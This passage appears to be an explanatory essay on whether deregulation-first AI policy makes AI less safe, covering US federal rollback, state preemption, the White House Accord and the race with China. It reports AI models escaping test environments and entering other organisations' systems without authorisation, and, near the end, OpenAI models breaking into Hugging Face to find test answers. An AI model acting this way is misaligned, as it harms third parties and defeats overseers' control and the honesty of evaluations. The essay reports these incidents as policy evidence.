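# Does deregulation-first AI policy make AI less safe? The critics' case, the evidence and the replies

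## What deregulation-first AI policy is and what the dispute is about

Under a deregulation-first AI policy, a government removes, blocks or postpones binding rules on artificial intelligence, and adds new ones only after someone has shown harm. The purpose is to let companies build and release AI systems faster. The opposite approach uses advance rules, which are legal duties that apply before harm occurs, such as getting a permit, running a test, undergoing an audit or disclosing information. World Commerce Review's *The EU’s digital deregulation push* contrasts European digital law, which mostly works through advance rules, with the approach of American regulators, who tend to step in only once evidence of harm has emerged.

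Critics argue that deregulation-first policy makes AI less safe. They expect it to lead to misaligned systems, which pursue something their developers or users did not intend, as well as biased decisions, misinformation and harm for which no one is held responsible. Defenders reply that early rules delay useful products, protect large firms from smaller competitors and often fail to prevent the harm they target.

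Few people on either side want no rules at all or a permit for everything. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is a leading defender of the American approach, and he sees the dispute as one over defaults. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he likened precaution to a red light and freedom to experiment to a green one, with many hybrids in between. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told Congress that it could still consider federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. The default determines whether a company must show that a system is safe before releasing it or a government must show that it is harmful before restricting it. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that American leaders have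 gone back and forth between self-regulation and strict approval before release.

### Repealing, blocking and postponing

A government can repeal a rule already in force, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI and called its requirements "onerous" (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Repeal gives researchers the best chance of a comparison, because the same companies worked first under the rule and then without it.

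Blocking stops someone else from making or enforcing a rule. In the United States this is usually done through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in Congress in 2025, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, records further federal attempts that year. Its directors, Kak and Myers-West, objected that the state rules at risk were targeted and easy to administer. The effect of blocking is harder to measure than the effect of repeal because nobody knows which laws the states would have passed or how well they would have enforced them.

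Postponement keeps a rule in law but delays when it applies. The EU's AI Act was to apply its duties on high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. Perugini's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* explains that a later regulation postponed them. Companies may still prepare for a postponed rule, so some of its costs and benefits can come before it applies. The European Commission also withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Because the directive never took effect, the result resembles blocking for anyone who might have relied on it.

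Politicians seldom use the word "deregulation". According to CEPA's *Europe Tech Regulation*, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, avoids "deregulate" in part because she spent her first term expanding tech regulation. American supporters prefer "light touch". Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) uses that phrase for a federal approach based on existing legal doctrines that addresses harms rather than speculative risks.

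Preemption and deregulation are also different, though they often occur together. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress rather than the states to act, and to act decisively. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees possible benefits in a federal AI law provided that it overrides state laws. Preemption becomes deregulation when the federal law removes state duties and puts nothing comparable in their place. Advocacy groups expressed this fear in a 2026 letter, available on the Check My Ads website, and asked Congress for minimum federal standards that states could add to. Measures that help the industry are not always deregulation either. An article in Lawfare points out that the CHIPS Act boosts American competitiveness in AI, yet few would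 call it deregulation.

### The range of tools

A guardrail is any limit on how people build or use an AI system, whether a law or the company itself sets it. Guardrails differ greatly in what they demand, so a government may reject licences but keep disclosure duties, or reject both and still let injured people sue. Several of the examples below come from *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), a position paper in favour of regulation.

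| Tool | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator's permission before release | China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI contained a blanket licence; the final version dropped it (Abiri) |
| Test | Evidence of safety from trials before sale | US law has required rigorous clinical trials of new drugs since the thalidomide disaster (Eguiluz and colleagues) |
| Audit | An outsider's check of the system or its results | The AI Now Institute wants independent testing throughout a system's life |
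| Disclosure | Information for users, regulators or the public | California's SB 243 sets disclosure duties for companion chatbots (Eguiluz and colleagues) |
| Liability | Payment for harm after it has happened | A customer sues over a defective product that contains a faulty algorithm |
| Voluntary commitment | Whatever the company has promised, with no legal duty to keep it | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests (AI Now Institute) |

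Licences, tests, audits and disclosure duties apply before harm occurs, while liability applies afterwards, though the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand. Defenders of deregulation therefore rely on liability more than any other tool, and their case depends a good deal on how well it works.

### The critics' case

The claim about misalignment is that competition pushes developers to test less. Testing delays the release of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, so without a legal duty that binds every competitor, the developer that tests longest risks falling behind. With less testing, a model with aims its makers did not intend is more likely to reach users before anyone notices. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that racing nations will dismantle the oversight that might have stopped them and then deploy systems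 they cannot control. The AI Now Institute argues more simply that companies cannot be responsible for evaluating themselves. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) reported that by October 2026 the leaders of the major frontier developers were themselves calling for a slowdown and for regulation, and she proposed embedding independent reviewers right away. The argument for mandatory testing is open to doubt because a duty to test prevents harm only if some available test would have caught the fault.

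Eguiluz and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism for bias. AI systems learn from historical data, and past decisions about jobs, loans or policing reflect racial, gender and economic prejudice. Where no law requires reporting or a fairness audit, nobody has to check for this prejudice, and every organisation that uses the system repeats it. The result is often disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral has a markedly worse effect on one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A rejected applicant can rarely detect this, because doing so requires comparing many decisions.

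Their Dutch example is SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020 a court held that SyRI violated human rights because it was opaque and disproportionately targeted low-income communities. The case shows that such a system can go into use without adequate checks, but also that a court was able to stop one years before the AI Act existed.

On misinformation, Abiri points to three kinds of missing rule: provenance checks, which record where an image or recording came from; disclosure mandates, which tell the audience that a machine made it; and liability, which gives someone a reason to prevent abuse. Without them, he argues, fabrications spread at machine scale and people lose the means to tell them from real material. Eguiluz and colleagues point to a fake audio recording of a candidate that went viral during Slovakia's 2023 elections. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash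 will shape future regulation* (2025) also describes a feedback loop, in which false output from one model enters the material that later models present as fact. Provenance, disclosure and liability rules would be easier to enforce against a company that sells a voice generator than against an anonymous person who uses one from abroad, so how much they would prevent depends on who made the fake and which tool they used.

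An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no one is obliged to report it, explain it or pay for it. Suppose a welfare office relies on a scoring system. If no rule requires the office to disclose this or keep records, a person who loses a benefit may not learn that software was involved, and so cannot contest its reasoning. Officials can blame the software, and its vendor can blame the officials. Eguiluz and colleagues describe the outcome as decisions for which nobody bears full responsibility. Blocking state AI laws can widen the gap. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document on a proposed ban on such laws, the ban's wording would also have stopped wrongful-death suits and claims over mistaken diagnoses, because courts count civil liability as a form of regulation.

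AI products and institutions as a whole form a brittle ecosystem when one failure spreads widely or goes unnoticed, because many rely on the same systems or no outsider can check them. Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* (2026) argues that preempting state and local rules without a strong national framework shifts power to a few federal chokepoints and a handful of dominant vendors, and takes away tools that communities use to prevent harm. A fault at one of those vendors would then reach many customers, and fewer people would be able to catch it.

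Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for emerging technologies, disputes the premise. He told Congress in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025) that the largest cloud provider held only about 30% of its market and that 11 developers had built models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024. These figures are evidence against a monopoly, but they are less relevant to brittleness, which depends on how many hospitals, banks or agencies have chosen the same supplier and on whether outsiders can inspect it.

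Several critics add that deregulation defeats its own purpose. The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) told a House committee that the absence of early guardrails "multiplies harms, destabilizes markets, and erodes public trust". Brookings cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of US adults had concerns about AI, and predicts that documented abuses will slow adoption and bring regulation back. The survey is weak evidence for either prediction, since people can worry about a product and still use it every day.

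Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's lag in technology stems from deeper features of its legal and economic system rather than from its strict digital laws. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) lists the four she names: a fragmented single market, scarce venture capital, bankruptcy laws and attitudes that punish failure, and immigration policies that fail to attract talent. Bradford grants that digital rules sometimes impede innovation. Her argument therefore weakens the case for wholesale deregulation, but it doesn't show that any particular rule does little harm to innovation.

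### The defenders' case

Defenders start from permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try out a new technology without getting permission first, with any legal restraint or compensation coming afterwards. Thierer and a co-author contrasted it with the precautionary principle in *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, a 2018 essay in Communications of the ACM. Their recommendations still include "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems", and they named police use of profiling software as a field that may need closer control.

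Much of their confidence rests on existing law. Someone injured by a faulty algorithm can sue under product-defect, tort or contract law, and the Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive practices whatever technology a company uses. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson gives the fullest academic version of this argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that general principles last longer than rules for one technology, which he calls "bespoke but brittle". Thierer cites the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which stated in 2024 that the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else.

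Some people who make this argument also favor limiting liability. Chilson wants Congress to limit the liability of general-purpose model developers when third parties misuse their models, and the 2018 essay recommends expanding similar immunities for intermediaries. One reason for such limits is that a developer cannot foresee every use. But if Congress narrowed liability while removing advance rules, existing law would cover less than the argument's proponents assume.

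Another objection to AI regulation is that lawmakers don't know enough to write good rules. Dickinson, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that they cannot gather the local and changing knowledge that detailed rules require. He adds that agencies often fail to update their rules because their own procedures are so burdensome. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato, in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026), compares anyone who presumes to know where AI is heading to someone who presumed to know in 1996 where the internet was heading. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* applies the objection to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose fixed thresholds may not hold up as the technology changes. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, also expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier technologies.

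Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which is that early on a society can easily change a technology but can't foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. Economists have modelled the trade-off between waiting to learn more and acting while change is still easy, and the better choice depends heavily on whether the harm is reversible.

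A separate complaint is that compliance costs fall harder on small companies. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over millions of customers, while a start-up may have to give up the product. Chilson relies on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out. Dickinson gives an example from social media. After Mississippi required platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Differences between state laws add to the burden, and in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer warns that the growing patchwork will burden small application providers and open-source AI. The size of the burden depends partly on how the rules are designed. Eguiluz and colleagues point to the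 AI Act's support for smaller firms and its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

The remaining argument is that delay does harm, because people go without a useful product while it waits for permission. Thierer and his co-author blame slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers, for up to 15,000 deaths in the early 1980s. They also cite a model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional road deaths. Such an estimate is only as reliable as its assumption about how much safer the new product will be, which is what a test before release would try to find out.

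### Why the dispute is hard to settle

Counts of AI incidents are a poor guide to safety because they rise with use. Suppose a system causes 100 reported incidents in 10 million uses one year and 200 in 40 million the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million to 5 per million. A critic can accurately cite the rising count while a defender accurately cites the falling rate. Counts also depend on reporting. Journalists and lawyers look harder for incidents once a technology is famous, and a rule that requires companies to report incidents will raise the number on record.

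Comparing places is no easier. Ideally, the two jurisdictions would differ only in their AI rules, but Bradford's list shows that Europe and the United States differ in many other ways. American states are more alike, but companies often build one product for the whole country, and Thierer complains that they will then follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. If he is right, California's law may protect and burden people in states without rules, and a comparison between states will show little difference even if the law had a large effect.

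Long trends have a similar weakness. Eguiluz and colleagues credit safety regulation with much of the improvement in aviation, where the odds of a fatal crash fell from about 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved over those decades. Isolating the effect of the rules would require knowing the counterfactual, or what would have happened under different rules with everything else the same.

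Harms are also easier to see than forgone benefits. The family of someone killed by a faulty product can name the victim, while nobody can identify the patients a delayed drug would have saved. Thierer and his co-author rightly emphasize this. But the harms a rule prevents are also hard to see. When a drug trial keeps a dangerous medicine off the market, nobody can identify the people it saved. A regulator who approves a bad product faces public blame, and so does a government that repealed a rule shortly before a disaster, whether or not the rule would have made a difference.

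### Four questions for each case

General arguments will not get past these difficulties, but a particular case sometimes can, if it allows an answer to four questions.

1. Did a government remove or withhold a rule? Some harms occur where a binding rule was already in force. Those are failures of design or enforcement, and they tell against the rule rather than against deregulation.
2. Would the rule have covered the event? A disclosure duty for chatbots does nothing about a driverless car, and even a rule on the right subject may exempt the company or system involved, or start too late.
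3. Did measurable harm follow? Deaths, injuries, wrongful rejections and money lost are measurable, at least roughly. A loss of trust in elections may be real and still leave nothing that a researcher can compare with another country or year.
4. What did people gain without the rule? The gain might be earlier access to a treatment, a lower price, or a small competitor that survived. If nobody has measured it, the case can show that the missing rule did damage without showing that the rule would have been worth its cost.

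## The US federal rollback and the race with China

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and for fifteen months it was the closest thing the United States had to federal rules for frontier models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI.

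Biden's order mainly required companies to disclose information, a lighter burden than the dispute over it suggests. Most of the order concerned how federal agencies should buy, use and study AI, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to government. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training run, on how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. In September 2024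 the department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office.

The reporting duties in Biden's order ended when it was repealed. The order had let developers release a model without permission, even after reporting worrying test results, so the government lost information but no power to block releases. It is hard to tell whether the repeal made any model more dangerous, because the reports went only to officials and outside researchers have no baseline for comparison. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card three months after the repeal, but the order had never required developers to publish one.

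### The fight over state laws

With the federal duties gone, most of the binding rules written specifically for AI were state laws, and Republicans in Congress tried to block those next. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Abiri recounts that the ban's supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

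Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the plan included removing regulations, considering a state's regulatory climate for AI in funding decisions and reviewing past actions of the Federal Trade Commission. The review complicates the defenders' case, because they rely on the commission to police AI under existing law. But the plan also prioritised model evaluations, research on how models work internally and biosecurity. The administration was willing to fund safety research, but it dropped most of the duties that might have made companies act on it.

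On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to do by executive order part of what the Senate had refused to do by statute. Because a president cannot override a state law without Congress or a court, the order relied on lawsuits and funding threats. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", had the Commerce Department list problematic ones, and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would leave alone laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

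After six months, the order had little visible effect. ABC News reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no indication of suing a state or withholding money, although the Justice Department has acted against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include companies and academics, said state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, with Republicans among the sponsors. In Illinois, a bill on frontier models passed almost unanimously.

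The number of bills is a rough measure, since most bills die and nobody knows how many would have been introduced without the order. Legislators had also moved from sweeping measures, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, to narrower ones on chatbots, employers and catastrophic risk. The same report traces this shift to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as too onerous for the industry, so states were already weighing the burden of regulation without prompting from the order.

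The White House also went back to Congress with a national policy framework, which proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*). In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws related to AI development for three years and extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the bill would also write existing federal programmes into statute.

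On that wording, the draft would probably override state rules on frontier developers but not those on how employers or chatbot companies use AI. Whether this amounts to deregulation depends on what the federal programmes would require of those developers in return. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and prominent members of both parties attacked it. The draft also had to compete for attention. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that same week and that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the day after.

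### The Accord, and the bill that failed the same day

In August 2026 the administration agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration kept the text private, which annoyed smaller labs. Defenders of deregulation often warn that rules favour large firms, but this informal arrangement seems to have favoured them too, because they took part in the talks.

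By September technology executives were asking for rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their warnings meeting intransigence in Washington. Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But on 29 September *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill and that no committee action would come before the November election.

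That same day Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training frontier models should have:

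1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep the model from hacking or from entering systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
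4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

The wording about hacking came after three of the signatories disclosed, over several months, that their models had got out of test environments. The accord's design is serious and resembles the way companies control their financial accounts, but it includes no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the document only "a start". The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

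A few hours before the White House released that text, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives its main provisions, which differ from the accord's as follows.

| Matter | White House Accord | Warner's bill |
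|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Outside check | An auditor whom the company hires | Access for the board at least 45 days before release |
| Incidents | Reports to the company's own directors | Reports to government within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Force | A promise | Enforceable standards |

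Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill's failure therefore doesn't show how a vote would have gone. Cruz was not arguing against all rules. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and he wanted any federal standard to also address the patchwork of state laws. He said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called that day for mandatory testing of frontier models on national-security grounds.

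Warner's bill probably would not have directly prevented the incidents behind the accord. The board's 45 days of access would begin only when a model was nearing release, and those models had escaped during testing. The reporting duty would have been more useful, because companies would have had to tell officials about each incident by a deadline instead of choosing when to disclose it.

The accord was given deadlines on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies only "will aim to" hold a meeting by that date, in the wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's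 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone outside it having examined a model. Still, the deadlines make it possible to catch a company breaking its promise, which nobody could have done in September.

### Does deregulation help win the race?

American officials most often cite competition with China as their reason for avoiding new rules. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes strategic sense only if a lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow progress, and racing without them makes a country more secure on balance, and he thinks all three assumptions are false. Some of them look more plausible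 on the evidence from 2026 than he allows.

Abiri claims that no single advantage in AI lasts long, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. AI is software, and its methods spread through published papers, departing staff and the models themselves. Abiri's claim fits the position at the end of 2026, when the strongest public models are American and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

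But a gap of some months can last even if each advantage is temporary. If American labs reach every new capability six months before Chinese labs do, each advantage disappears within six months, but the United States is always ahead. The two-percent figure dates from early 2025, and the gap has not closed since.

The defenders' best evidence is the US lead in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, other things equal, a training run that takes one month in Tennessee would take more than fourteen in Inner Mongolia. The comparison covers only two sites, and China can spread work over many smaller ones. China has abundant electricity but too few chips. Huawei makes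 far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Fixing such a shortage takes years, much longer than copying an algorithm, although the Chinese lab DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

So the US lead may well be more durable than Abiri allows, but it is much less clear that deregulation produced it. The advantage in chips owes a good deal to Nvidia and its suppliers, and is partly due to American export controls, which are binding federal rules. Reporting red-team results to the Commerce Department did not reduce the supply of chips. The part of the Action Plan that could widen the gap is its support for building data centres and semiconductor plants, and a government could speed up construction and power connections while keeping every disclosure duty for AI models.

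Abiri disputes the assumption that rules slow progress. He reports that companies find well-designed governance helps them develop products, and he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. Neither point is strong evidence. Companies that chose a governance framework are likely to speak well of it. Emissions standards created demand for cleaner cars, but a duty to file reports creates no comparable demand. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

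It is better to estimate how much delay a specific rule would cause. Under Warner's bill, a developer would have to give the safety board access at least 45 days before release. If the developer already spends that long on final testing, the added delay is close to zero. If the model would otherwise have gone out at once, every release comes 45 days later, which is a quarter of a six-month lead. That delay matters, but it does not grow with each model. The tenth model is also 45 days late, because researchers can start on the next model while the board examines the last one. A rule that took up researchers' time throughout development would be worse, since it would slow progress instead of shifting release dates.

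Defenders can reply that the 45 days are only the part of the bill with a specific figure. The board would also set enforceable technical standards, and nobody knows how strict they would be or how long a dispute over them might delay a model. Cruz raised a similar objection, and it is fair, but it supports narrow powers and a quick appeal more than having no rule.

China regulates its own AI companies. They must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many generative AI services to the public. These rules may explain part of China's lag, but no one can say how much, because the chip shortage affects the same companies at the same time.

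**A net gain in security.** Abiri's third objection is the most serious, because it would hold even if the lead were permanent and regulation did slow development. He uses a timescale from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He argues that deregulation exposes a country to cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term, and to wider access to biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, he expects a race to deploy systems that nobody can control.

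The near-term claim gained some support in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The models in the other disclosed incidents were also American. A larger lead over China would not protect Americans from such failures. The medium-term claim has less evidence so far, because predictions about biological weapons rest on what models could help someone do. The Trump administration still seems to take the danger seriously, because its Action Plan includes biosecurity measures. Nobody can yet test the long-term claim, although Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

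The best reply is that someone will build these systems first, and that Americans are safer if it is an American company. For example, when AI companies found cryptographic weaknesses in late 2026, they and the White House were able to assess the findings together, and concluded that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". If a Chinese laboratory had found the weaknesses first, it might have kept them secret and used them. Defenders can add that American restraint does not bind China, so if only the US slows down, China will still build the dangerous system.

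This is a good argument for staying ahead, but it supports deregulation only where a rule would reduce the lead more than it improved safety. Incident reports and early government access seem to do more for safety than they take away from the lead. The cryptography example worked out because companies told officials what they had found. A disclosure duty would require them to do so every time, even when the news was embarrassing or the company was about to sell shares. Warner argued much the same in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), saying that the country can have stronger safety rules without losing the race. A licence that held models back for a year could reduce the lead more than it improved safety, especially if Chinese labs stayed only some months behind.

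### What a patchwork of state laws costs

Supporters of preemption also argue that differing state laws are costly, an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China. Cruz raised this patchwork of laws when he objected to Warner's bill. Roll Call's account includes no estimate of its cost.

The best-known figures come from privacy law. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), projected that separate privacy laws in all fifty states would impose more than $1 trillion in out-of-state costs over ten years, at least $200 billion of it on small businesses. They wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Not every state has passed such a law. The total also includes everything that one state's law costs businesses in other states, and much of that is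 the cost of protecting people's data, which an equally strict national law would also impose. To find the cost of the patchwork itself, one would have to subtract the cost of that national law.

California commissioned a more transparent estimate for its own privacy law. In 2019 Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consultancy working for the state's attorney general, put the initial cost of compliance at up to $55 billion. It assumed a cost for each size of firm, from $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500, and multiplied each cost by the number of firms of that size. On those assumptions, a ten-person company pays $5,000 per worker and a company of 5,000 people pays $400. The estimate supports the claim that fixed compliance costs fall harder on small firms, but it covers one law in one state, so it doesn't measure differences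 between states.

The cost of complying with a second state's law depends on how much it overlaps with the first. If complying with one law costs a start-up $50,000 and the next law repeats nine-tenths of it, the added cost is closer to $5,000. Illinois legislators based their frontier-model bill on laws from California and New York and added a requirement for an independent audit, so for a developer that already complies in those two states, the extra cost is mainly the audit. Laws on hiring, chatbots and medical software overlap less, but a company that makes a product in only one of these areas can ignore the other laws.

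Thierer also complains that companies will follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. If they do, they will run one compliance programme instead of fifty, and most of the expense of the patchwork will disappear. The remaining objection is that Californian legislators are governing people in Texas who cannot vote them out. That is reasonable on democratic grounds, and a federal law would answer it. But it is separate from the objection about expense, and supporters of preemption cannot count both in full against the same rule.

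The case for a federal standard is strong where obeying one state's law means breaking another's. It is also strong for small firms that must at least read fifty statutes to find out which ones apply to them. Neither argument shows how strict the standard should be. The Senate's September draft and the House's ten-year ban would both have ended the patchwork by overriding state laws. The Senate draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, whereas the House ban would have put nothing in the state laws' place.

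### Distrust and backlash

Surveys show that the public wants AI rules, which supports part of the critics' warning about distrust and backlash. Gallup found in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

The surveys give much less support to the idea that deregulation caused the worry. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The jump came just after the release of ChatGPT, well over a year before Trump revoked Biden's order, and the figure had hardly changed five months after the revocation. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found about half of Italians and Greeks more concerned than excited, roughly the same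 share as in the United States, even though the EU's AI Act applies in both countries. Few respondents anywhere could have described the rules they lived under, and concern is not quite the same as distrust. But if missing rules were the main source of public unease, these figures ought to show some difference between periods or countries.

The most dramatic sign of a backlash came in November 2026, when ten states held votes on local data-centre measures, 41 of them by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the industry on nearly all the measures. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) found one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents raised local concerns about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a law on testing frontier models would have addressed none of these. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’*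 (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly have taken before the election was a fairly weak measure on what AI adds to household power bills.

The prediction that regulation will come back has proved more accurate. Legislators, including Republicans, introduced more state bills after the December 2025 order than before it, and Trump, who had revoked a reporting duty, later asked companies for auditors and board committees. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm results to leave the patchwork in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Frightening incidents and heavy lobbying on both sides would probably have produced some of this under any president.

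Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said that if an AI catastrophe struck before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. The same day, Cruz warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". Congress is more likely to legislate that way if it waits for a catastrophe before bringing rules back, which should worry defenders of light regulation at least as much as their critics.

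## Frontier AI labs and the Hugging Face breach

The most serious of the escapes that led to the White House Accord began at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, to look for the answers to the test. This was a clear case of misalignment that harmed another company, because no one at OpenAI had told the models to attack it.

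The harm was small compared with what critics of deregulation fear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The breach matters to the dispute over regulation mainly because OpenAI had weeks of warnings beforehand and arguably no legal duty to report any of them.

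### What OpenAI knew, and when it told others

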